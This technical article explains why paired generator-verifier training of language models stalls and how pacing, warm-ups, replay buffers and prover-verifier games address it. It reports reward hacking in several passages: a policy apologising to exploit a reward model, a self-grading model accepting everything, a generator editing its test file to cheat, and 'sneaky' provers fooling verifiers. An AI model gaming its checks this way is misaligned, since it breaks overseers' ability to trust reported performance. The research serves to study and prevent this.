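# Why generator and verifier models trained against each other stop improving, and how to restart them

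## How paired training works and what counts as a stall

Generator-verifier training is a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model, called the generator, writes solutions to problems, and a verifier judges them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the generator to make solutions like the approved ones more likely. In the simplest version, the verifier never changes. It may be a program that compares final answers with an answer key, or a trained model that has been frozen. In co-training, the generator and verifier are both models that learn in the same run, each from the other's current output.

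People train verifiers partly because a generator trained for long enough against a fixed verifier tends to find the verifier's mistakes, and partly because many tasks have no automatic check. For example, a program can't check a mathematical proof by comparing a final number with an answer key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* on scores from human experts.

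The drawback is that the generator's training signal now changes, partly in response to the generator. Such pairs can improve for a while and then stop improving or get worse. Co-training has stalled when it no longer improves true performance, meaning correctness measured against ground truth. Ground truth is a check that neither model can change, such as an answer key, a program run or a proof checker.

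### One step of co-training

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes pseudocode for a typical paired training loop. The generator is a small language model that solves math problems, each with a reference answer.

1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the problem, the reference answer and one solution at a time, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. That score is the reward.
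3. The algorithm compares the 16 rewards with one another and gives each solution an advantage, a number for how far it scored above or below its group.
4. The generator's weights shift so that solutions with positive advantages become more probable and the others less so. A penalty limits how far the model moves from a reference copy of itself.
5. The verifier gets its own update. The algorithm picks one solution that a rule-based answer checker accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer. The verifier's weights then shift to widen the gap between its scores for the two.

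Step 5 relies on the answer checker rarely accepting wrong solutions, even though it rejects many correct ones. On a benchmark of maths solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, more than a third. Hong and colleagues attribute these rejections to answers in unusual formats. The checker is therefore a harsh and somewhat arbitrary reward, but a nearly clean source of positive examples for the verifier.

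Other systems follow the same steps on a different schedule. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates blocks of generator updates with blocks of verifier updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) retrained its reward model between rounds on fresh samples from the generator and mixed 10% of older data back in.

### What differs between systems

Some pairs have opposed incentives. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) writes the objective for such a pair as

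$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(v(x,\,g(x;\theta);\,\phi),\;c(x,y)\big)\big]$$

where *g* is the generator with weights θ, *v* is the verifier with weights φ, and *c* stands for correctness. Training moves φ to make the quantity in brackets large, which means telling correct solutions from generated ones. It moves θ the other way, toward solutions that the verifier cannot tell from correct ones. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has the same structure: a discriminator learns to separate real examples from a generator's imitations. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a reward model can sit inside the discriminator, so that the contest itself produces a reward function.

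Cooper's generator and verifier, by contrast, have compatible objectives, at least as long as the verifier's labels are good. The verifier is trained to score correct solutions above wrong ones, and the generator is trained to earn high scores. A generator that wrote only correct solutions would not make the verifier do worse on its own objective.

Cooper also keeps its two models separate. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) instead had one model write responses and grade them against a checklist of requirements, which saves running a second model. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also uses one model for both roles, but trains generation and self-verification as separate objectives. A generator update can raise the reward from a separate verifier only by shifting the output toward what that verifier already scores highly. If the two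 roles share weights, the update can also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient, and the reward alone doesn't show which change raised it. Dash and colleagues also worry that a model is most likely to overrate the responses it writes most easily.

The verifier also needs labels to train on. Cooper's ultimately come from an answer key. Human experts can supply them too, but this costs more as the problems get harder. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses neither. One model answers each problem many times, and the majority answer becomes a provisional label. If most of the samples give the same wrong answer, the label is wrong too, and only the same model, in its verifier role, can catch the error.

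In a related training loop, a form of self-play, a proposer sets tasks for a solver instead of judging its answers. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model takes both roles and all the tasks concern code. A software environment validates each proposed task and determines its correct answer, so ground truth exists even for tasks no human has looked at. The solver is rewarded for correct answers and the proposer for the quality of its tasks. In one variant they tested, the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. The proposer cannot corrupt the verdicts in this set-up, but it can still set tasks that teach the solver nothing, because of the training algorithm's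 arithmetic.

### GRPO and the group that carries no signal

That algorithm is very often group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeekMath introduced. Earlier methods trained an extra network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a given problem. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the model's other attempts at the same problem as the yardstick. For a group of *G* samples with rewards *r*, the advantage of sample *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

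$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose six of eight attempts at one problem are right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +0.54 and −1.62, but the difference doesn't matter here.) *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) simplifies the advantage of a right answer to the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, here √(2/6). Rare outcomes therefore carry more weight, and a single right answer among eight would get +2.65.

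Now suppose all eight are right. The mean reward is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero when all eight are wrong. In both cases the generator learns nothing from the problem, even though the verdicts may be perfectly accurate. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the weights can still change, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back toward its reference copy, but this penalty carries no information about the problem.

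Between these extremes the signal varies smoothly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one problem equals the group's standard deviation times a direction that points from the wrong answers toward the right ones. With *k* right answers out of *G*, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. For eight attempts it is 0.50 at an even split, 0.43 with six right, 0.33 with seven, and 0 with eight. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a group of eight, this is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, 43% at 0.9, and 66% at 0.95. So a generator that keeps improving on a fixed set of problems gradually loses its training signal. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates,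 Bay and Yearick put the unanimous share at 44% for groups of eight.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured this during training. They track the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have practically no spread, and report rates of 28–45% for ordinary GRPO across model sizes, while the usual loss and accuracy curves looked stable. Over 245 configurations the rate early in training explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Some of that correlation must come from the design, since the configurations differ in model size and problem difficulty, and both affect final accuracy by themselves. As an early warning the rate still seems useful, because it costs nothing to compute. (The "collapse" in their title belongs to the advantages. Accuracy may simply stay flat.)

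In co-training, the rewards in the formula are the verifier's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct. A verifier that adds the same amount to every score does no damage, because subtracting the mean removes it. A verifier that accepts everything gives every group zero spread, even when half the solutions are wrong. A verifier that ranks a wrong solution above a right one makes the update favor the wrong one.

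How often a group agrees also depends on how varied the generator's output is. The standard measure of this is entropy, which Chae and colleagues compute as the average negative log probability of the tokens the model writes. High entropy means the model spreads probability over many continuations. When entropy is near zero, the model writes almost the same thing every time, so eight attempts usually get the same verdict. Chae and colleagues found that entropy falls during self-play, much as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. It fell more slowly when they froze the proposer and trained only the solver, probably because training both roles puts twice the optimisation pressure on one set of weights.

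### Plateau, collapse and cycling

One form of stall is a plateau, where true performance stays flat while training continues. Dash and colleagues produced a clear example by using a frozen copy of their initial model as the verifier. They measured instruction following on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The model scored 73.89% at the start and 73.83% after 200 steps. The same recipe reached 82–84% with stronger verifiers, so the optimiser was working and the plateau came from verdicts that carried too little information. The frozen verifier was not co-trained, but a generator is in much the same position when its co-trained verifier stops learning.

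In a collapse, true performance falls as one of the models settles on a degenerate behaviour. When Dash and colleagues let a single model grade its own responses and train on the grades without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this always-yes collapse because the model, when acting as verifier, comes to accept nearly every response and every checklist item. Trained verifiers can also break down more visibly. *ProofVerifier* (2026) lists repeated phrases, self-interruptions and abrupt verdicts with little justification. In the cases it inspected, severe decline often followed these signs within 5 to 10 steps.

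Cycling is harder to see because each update makes sense on its own and training looks healthy at any given moment. Both models keep changing in response to each other, but they return to earlier behaviour without net progress. For example, a verifier might learn to reject padded answers. The generator then shifts to short answers in a confident tone, the verifier retrains on those and gets worse at catching padding, and the generator returns to padding.

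### Why the reward curve cannot settle it

The reward is a poor guide to progress during training because of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term for optimisation that raises the measured reward while degrading the objective behind it. A generator can exploit even a trivial flaw. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

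Cooper offers a controlled comparison. Hong and colleagues trained the same starting model against their verifier twice, once with the verifier frozen and once with updates. In the frozen run the training reward shot up to nearly 1.0. Around step 120 accuracy on a standard maths benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%, and the average over five benchmarks ended at 38.91%, from 54.93% before training. In the co-trained run the reward hovered around 0.5 and the average rose to 58.02%. Anyone who chose between the two by their reward curves would have kept the ruined model. (The rule-based checker on its own reached 57.48%, so co-training averted a disaster but bought only half a point over a reward from ground truth.)

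A model can also get worse while its reward holds steady at 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stayed at about 0.50. The engineers first suspected that outputs were hitting the length limit, but the collapse recurred after they doubled the limit, which left the reward itself as the cause.

Fixed verifiers do not always end this badly. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, with pretrained language models grading the answers against rubrics. Models trained with two inexpensive verifiers scored on average 1 and 3 points below those trained with the best verifier tested. Very weak verifiers did harm. An 8-billion-parameter model graded by its own starting model also ended below its untrained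 baseline, even though that verifier agreed fairly well with much stronger ones. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), however, a frozen verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks, and its error rate rose as the generator changed. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a fixed verifier works while the generator's output stays close to the kind the verifier can already judge.

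Co-training makes the reward even harder to interpret, because it depends on both the generator's solutions and the verifier's current scoring. A rising reward may come from better solutions, a laxer verifier or a newly exploited flaw. A flat reward may equally mean that training has plateaued or that the solutions and the strictness of the grading are improving at the same pace. High agreement between the models isn't reassuring either, since Wang and colleagues warn that generators and evaluators that adapt to each other can develop shared blind spots. Regular checks against ground truth on problems outside the training set distinguish these cases. Cycling can look like a plateau on an accuracy curve, so detecting it also requires running the current verifier on much older generator solutions to see whether it now accepts errors it used to reject.

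## Cycling and vanishing gradients in adversarial training, and how updates are paced

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, the best-studied case of two models training against each other. The generator turns random noise into a sample, typically an image. The discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a sample is real rather than generated. The discriminator is a kind of trained verifier, but it checks resemblance to real data rather than correctness.

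Goodfellow and colleagues alternated *k* discriminator updates with one generator update, and used *k* = 1 in their experiments. They also showed that if a sample has probability *p* under the real data and *q* under the generator, the best possible discriminator outputs *p* / (*p* + *q*). Training should therefore end with the generator matching the data and the discriminator outputting ½ everywhere.

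Many GANs never reached that point. In some, the two models kept circling, and in others the generator stopped learning because the discriminator had become too accurate. Changing how fast one model trains relative to the other can help when the discriminator is too accurate, but it is much less reliable at stopping the circling, as a very small example shows.

### Why the two models circle

Take a game in which each player controls one number. One player chooses *x* to make *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* small, and the other chooses *y* to make it large. At *x* = *y* = 0 neither player can gain by moving alone, so that point is the equilibrium. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, then

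$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The cross terms cancel, so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the players start. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance doubles in about 140 steps. With smaller steps, the players still spiral outward, but more slowly.

If the players alternate, so that *y* responds to the new *x*, then *x*² − *ηxy* + *y*² stays exactly constant. The players therefore move around an ellipse, which is almost a circle for small steps. With η = 0.1 they cycle back to roughly where they started every 63 steps.

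One way to pace updates is to let one model learn faster than the other. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gave the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates. If the discriminator learns much faster, it stays close to its best response to the current generator, so the generator trains against something closer to a fixed objective. The paper proved that such training converges to a local equilibrium under certain conditions, one of which is that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed.

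The *xy* game fails that condition because *y* grows forever if *x* stays at 1. Unequal learning rates only stretch the ellipse, and taking several *y* steps in a row has the same effect as taking one longer *y* step. No choice of pace makes the players converge, but adding a term that pulls them toward a fixed point does. The anchors in a later section use this idea.

Training can also circle with discriminators more complicated than *xy*. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) found the same circling in a minimal GAN whose real data is a single point. A penalty on the discriminator's slope at the real data made training converge locally.

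### When the discriminator is too accurate

In the original GAN loss, the generator minimises log(1 − D). Write D as the logistic function of a raw score *a*, the logit. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a "non-saturating" alternative, in which the generator minimises −log D. The two losses have different slopes in *a*:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\log(1-D)=-D,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\big(-\log D\big)=-(1-D)$$

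Suppose the discriminator is 99% sure that a sample is fake, so D = 0.01. The gradient is then 0.01 in size under the original loss and 0.99 under the non-saturating loss. At D = ½, it is 0.5 under both. So the original loss gives the generator the smallest gradient when its samples are worst.

The non-saturating loss fixes only the loss's gradient with respect to the discriminator's output, and that gradient must still pass through the discriminator to reach the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied the common case in which real and generated samples barely overlap. In that case, there is a perfect discriminator whose output is flat around the samples. They froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude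 within 4,000 discriminator steps. Their analysis predicted that the non-saturating loss would instead produce very noisy updates.

Two findings are in tension over how to pace the updates. Heusel and colleagues' convergence argument requires the discriminator to stay close to its best response to the current generator, but Arjovsky and Bottou's results suggest that a discriminator at its best response may give the generator no useful gradient.

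### What changes when the output is text

A text generator samples each token, and gradients cannot pass back through a sampled choice, so the discriminator's score serves as a reward for reinforcement learning instead.

If the discriminator scores all eight samples in a GRPO group 0.01, the group provides no training signal. But if it scores four samples 0.010 and four 0.012, the mean is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are −1 and +1. GRPO would assign the same advantages if four solutions were clearly wrong and four clearly right. The gap of 0.002 may well be noise in the discriminator, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the update full-sized. Without that division, the advantages would be ±0.001 and the update would be tiny.

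The formula that converts D into a reward matters too. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) analyses this formula for a method called VARL, which combines an automatic check with a discriminator trained on human examples. A bug fix, for instance, must pass its unit tests and also look like a programmer wrote it. An output that fails the check gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets *g*(D), where D is the estimated probability that it came from the human examples.

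A natural choice for *g*, common in adversarial imitation learning, is the logit, log(D / (1 − D)), which equals −4.6 at D = 0.01. A correct fix would then earn less than a wrong one, so the generator would do better by failing the tests. Damani and colleagues also wanted rewards with an upper limit, since occasional huge rewards make updates erratic. Of the four formulas they considered, only *g*(D) = D satisfied both requirements. They compared the formulas only in theory and used *g*(D) = D in all their experiments. They also left out the division by the standard deviation in every method they tested, so their results don't show how much that division matters.

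Even with this reward, an overly accurate discriminator does damage. Suppose half of a group passes the tests. If D = 0.5 for the passing half, the advantages without the division are ±0.25. If D = 0.01, they are ±0.005. The discriminator has then muted the ground-truth signal along with its own. (Optimisers that rescale their steps would restore part of it.)

### Warming up

The first pacing remedy is to train the discriminator alone before the generator starts learning from it. A new discriminator's scores are close to arbitrary, so they give the generator little useful signal. Damani and colleagues trained only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. They did not test other warm-up lengths or training without a warm-up.

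Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, did test it. Their generator is a small model that learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone, and the discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the generator's. Before the contest starts, both models get one pass through the data. The generator learns to reproduce GPT-5-Chat's answers, while the discriminator practises telling the two sources apart. Chi and colleagues removed each half of this warm-up in turn for a generator with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the results:

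| Training | Held-out prompts | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no discriminator | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial, full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial, no generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, no discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training did slightly worse than plain imitation. Chi and colleagues think the discriminator lagged too far behind to give useful feedback. They think that without the generator's warm-up, the discriminator was too far ahead, because the early answers were so unlike GPT-5-Chat's that it could easily tell them apart. The differences are only one or two points, on one model, and Chi and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint partly by the same GPT-4o score. Still, this is direct evidence that the starting balance between generator and discriminator matters.

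The relative size of the models may matter for the same reason. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered the score of a 3-billion generator from 48.9 to 47.8. For a 7-billion generator, moving to a 14-billion discriminator changed the score little (50.8 to 50.5). A larger discriminator is presumably more accurate, so accuracy alone evidently doesn't make its scores useful for training.

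Freezing the discriminator doesn't solve the problem either. Chi and colleagues trained one in advance on a frozen generator's answers, then used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the generator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from GPT-5-Chat's style. When the discriminator kept learning, training ran for thousands of steps without this happening.

### Deciding when the discriminator may learn

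After the warm-up, VARL updates the discriminator only at steps where it correctly classifies less than 80% of the latest batch. Otherwise, the discriminator is left unchanged while the generator catches up. The discriminator also trains only on outputs that passed the automatic check, because it would otherwise learn to spot wrong answers, which already get no reward.

Wu, Brade and colleagues tied the discriminator's updates to recent reward in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025). Their generator plays chords under a live melody without seeing upcoming notes. Such models repeat a few safe chords when trained only for harmony. Wu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator that learns to tell generated chord sequences from those in a collection of songs.

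The extra reward is −log(1 − D), which is the original GAN loss with its sign reversed. It is nearly flat when D is small. Since the harmony reward is simply added to it, a discriminator that rejects everything would leave harmony in sole charge. To prevent that, training runs in two phases:

1. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator gets one update after every five generator updates.
2. From then on, it gets an update only if the discriminator-based reward, averaged over the last three generator updates, exceeds 1.0.

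A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 0.63, so the discriminator is not updated until it is more likely to accept the generated chords than to reject them. It was updated only 67 times during 1,000 generator updates, and 27 of those 67 came in the last 800 steps.

The discriminator clearly helped. On melodies held out from training, a measure of the effective number of distinct chord patterns rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the human-written songs. The share of melody notes that fit the current chord rose slightly, from 47.6% to 49.7%. The gain in variety held across three random seeds. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the system higher than an earlier one trained without a discriminator, for both speed of adaptation and sense of control. But these comparisons only test whether to have a discriminator. Wu and colleagues also varied the reward weights and the learning algorithm,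 but not the update schedule.

VARL's gate lets the discriminator learn until it is right four times out of five, while the music system's gate stops it long before that. Both teams report good results, so a wide range of settings may work, or the gates may contribute little. Neither study can rule out the second possibility.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, instead gave the discriminator three updates for every generator update, after a warm-up of 250 steps. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour, in this case worked solutions. The reward is the discriminator's logit.

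Counting updates is a poor way to compare how fast the two models learn, because a discriminator that gets one update in five can still learn faster if its learning rate is high enough. In the music system, the discriminator's peak learning rate was 180 times the generator's, while in VARL the two rates were equal.

Frequent updates did not guarantee stability either. Fanconi and colleagues varied how often they gave rewards when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 85.8% with sparse rewards, 78.8% with one reward per 15-token interval, and 38.4% with a reward at every token. Fine-tuning it only on the expert solutions gave 70.1%. Two other models scored 64.6% and 89.6% with token-level rewards, so the collapse was not universal. Fanconi and colleagues attribute it to the discriminator's mistakes in scoring individual tokens,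 which make the reward noisier when every token has its own score.

They also warn that the discriminator's accuracy can fall because the generator has learned to look like an expert without getting more answers right. In theory, accuracy should fall toward 50% as the generator comes to match the experts. An accuracy gate like VARL's responds the same way in both cases.

Fanconi and colleagues found that changing the range of allowed rewards or the number of samples per prompt had modest effects. They did not vary the three-to-one ratio. Adding agreement on the final answer to the discriminator's supervision had the largest effect, raising a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31% to 56%.

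### Cycling in practice

VARL also provides a rare example of something like the *xy* game in a language model. In one experiment the generator wrote stories, and Damani and colleagues compared a discriminator that read each story in full with one that read a separate model's short description of the plot, characters and style.

The discriminator that read full stories came to rely heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely during training, as one would expect if the discriminator penalized long stories, then short ones, and so on. When the discriminator read descriptions instead, training was steadier and the reward from the automatic judge was higher. Both versions used the same pacing rules, so those rules were evidently not enough to stop the swings.

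Wu and colleagues found a related effect when they let their discriminator, which normally reads only the chords, read the melody as well. The variety score fell from 26.6 to 23.5. They suspect that the extra information let the discriminator memorise particular pairs of melody and chords, which made its task too easy. Restricting a discriminator's input may therefore provide some of the benefit that people expect from slowing it down.

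Cycling also depends on forgetting, which is likelier when a discriminator trains only on the newest outputs. To counter it, Damani and colleagues keep two stores of generated outputs that passed the check:

- One holds the most recent outputs.
- The other holds a roughly uniform random sample of everything since training began.

Half of the generated examples in each discriminator batch come from each store. An old trick thus stays in the training data long after the generator has dropped it. (Fanconi and colleagues also reuse old outputs, from up to 50 batches.)

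Another VARL experiment shows the kind of behaviour this should encourage. The generator had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. With the flawed test as the only reward, the model cheated in over 96% of cases. VARL's generator also began to cheat around step 30, but its cheating rate soon fell to almost nothing and stayed there, ending at about 1%. Its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

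Damani and colleagues think cheating became so common that the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of machine output. This sign was useful because only 10% of the example solutions contained cheating. The stored samples may have kept the trick from returning, but Damani and colleagues did no run without them, and they didn't test the warm-up or the accuracy gate separately. They say that engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

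### Alternating phases of generation and verification

The remaining remedy is to alternate between generator and verifier training in long blocks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* does this on maths problems, with one model in both roles. After a number of generation steps, training switches to a verification phase that uses the answers the model has just written. Each verification batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, labelled using an answer key. The model's verdicts are never used as the generator's reward, so the two roles are not opponents, and the schedule only has to divide training between them.

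Verification is worth training separately because training only on generation can weaken it. After 1,000 steps of generation-only training, a 3-billion-parameter model's score at judging another model's solutions had fallen from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training only on verification raised the score to 65.7%. It also made the model about as good at solving problems as generation training did, with answers roughly 40% shorter.

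The study compared four schedules under the same settings. These are average accuracies over six maths benchmarks, by model size:

| Schedule | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both objectives in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verification first, then generation | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

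Alternating scored highest at every model size, and this experiment comes closest of all these to testing pacing by itself. Its advantage over mixing both objectives in every step was between 0.9 and 3.1 points. At 7 billion parameters, most of that advantage came from two small competition sets, AMC23 and AIME25, with 40 and 30 problems, while mixing was ahead by 0.6 and 1.5 points on the two largest benchmarks. At 3 billion, alternating was ahead on the large benchmarks and behind on the small ones. Separate phases probably help a little, but this is thin evidence for a general rule, and it comes from a pair trained with reliable labels.

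## Prover-verifier games: who moves first and what each side is rewarded for

Pacing changes how fast each model learns but not its objective. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) worked on the objectives instead in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The generator, or prover, tries to persuade a weaker verifier, and training succeeds if it ends with arguments that the verifier can check for itself. Success depends on what each model's loss rewards and on which model commits to a strategy first.

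### A message that the verifier can check

The game is about yes-or-no questions. The prover reads an input *x* and sends one message *z*. The verifier reads both and gives a probability for each answer. If *y* is the correct answer and 1 stands for yes, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{v}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{p}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)\big]$$

The verifier's loss is low when it outputs the correct answer. The prover's loss is low when the verifier outputs yes, whether or not that is correct. So the two losses favor the same verifier output when the correct answer is yes and opposite outputs when it is no.

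In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether the plus sign in a 10 × 10 image was blue or red. It could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

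Such a protocol should be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false yes. High accuracy during training doesn't establish soundness, because the verifier may have learned a quirk of this prover's messages that reveals the answer. To test for that, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and then either kept training the prover against it or optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, whereas one trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

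These figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Gradient training can evidently produce a sound verifier, but the experiment doesn't show that the verifier stays sound as training continues.

### Who commits first

Moving first has a particular meaning here. The leader fixes its strategy knowing that the other player will respond with its best reply, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If both choose at once, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing alone. Anil and colleagues worked through eight orders of play, which differ in who leads and in when the players see the input. They reduce to four cases:

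| Order of play | Is every equilibrium a complete and sound protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before the input appears | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before the input appears | No, but every such protocol is an equilibrium | The verifier ignores the messages |
| Prover commits first, and the verifier before the input appears | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
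| Verifier sees the input before committing | No | The verifier picks a constant rule that happens to be right |

When the verifier moves first, the prover's best reply will exploit any weakness in the verifier's rule, so the verifier does best by committing to a rule without weaknesses. If both move at the same time, they can get stuck with the prover sending noise and the verifier ignoring its messages, because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

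### Why one prover sends proofs and another sends blanks

Theorems 4 and 5 of the paper use a much smaller game to show how gradient training reaches a good or a bad outcome. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to say which after seeing only a token from the prover. The prover can send token 0 only when the input is 0 and token 1 only when the input is 1, so either token proves what the input is. It can also send token 2, a blank, whatever the input is.

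Let *a* be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when the input is 1, and *b* the probability that it sends token 0 when the input is 0. Let *qᵢ* be the probability the verifier assigns to "the input is 1" after seeing token *i*. The prover's loss, summed over the two inputs, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[a\log q_1+(1-a)\log q_2\big]-\big[(1-b)\log q_2+b\log q_0\big]$$

with the first bracket for input 1 and the second for input 0.

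Both proofs assume that the verifier always plays its best response to the current prover. It then sets *q*₁ close to 1, *q*₀ close to 0, and *q*₂ close to the share of blanks that come from input 1, which is (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*). A small smoothing term λ keeps all three strictly between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.05 and a prover that starts at *a* = *b* = 0.5, the values are *q*₁ = 0.95, *q*₀ = 0.05 and *q*₂ = 0.5.

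In Theorem 4 the prover's gradient treats the verifier as fixed:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=\log q_2-\log q_1<0,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=\log q_2-\log q_0>0$$

1. When the input is 1, a proof gets 0.95 from the verifier and a blank only 0.5, so training raises *a*.
2. When the input is 0, a blank gets 0.5 and an honest 0 only 0.05, so training lowers *b*.
3. More of the blanks now come from input 0, and the verifier lowers *q*₂ in response. At *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 it is down to 0.23.
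4. That makes proofs even more attractive when the input is 1, and *a* climbs to 1. From then on a missing proof means 0, and the code is honest.

In Theorem 5 the prover leads, so its gradient also includes the effect of *a* and *b* on *q*₂. The first derivative becomes

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=u-\log(1+u),\qquad u=\frac{1-b}{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}$$

This is positive, because log(1 + *u*) is smaller than *u*. At the same starting point the derivative changes from −0.65 to +0.26, so training now lowers *a*. Every proof the prover sends makes the remaining blanks less credible, and the prover needs blanks to get a yes when the input is 0. The derivative for *b* stays positive, so *a* and *b* both fall to zero. All messages are then blank and the verifier can only guess. The prover's loss is lower with only blanks (1.39) than with the honest code (3.14).

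The verifier reacts equally fast in both theorems, which differ only in whether the prover's update accounts for that reaction. In ordinary gradient training it doesn't, which is reassuring. Neither player can change what token 1 proves, which also gives this game an advantage over the *xy* game, whose players circle forever.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, researchers at OpenAI tried the idea on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They used grade-school maths problems with known answers, plus 100,000 synthetic ones. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

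The prover was a single model with two prompts. In its helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. Training ran for five rounds, each with two phases:

1. The verifier restarted from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
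2. The prover also restarted from its original weights and trained against the new verifier, on problems the verifier had not seen.

Only the stored solutions carried over from one round to the next. Like VARL's store of old outputs, they make cycling less likely.

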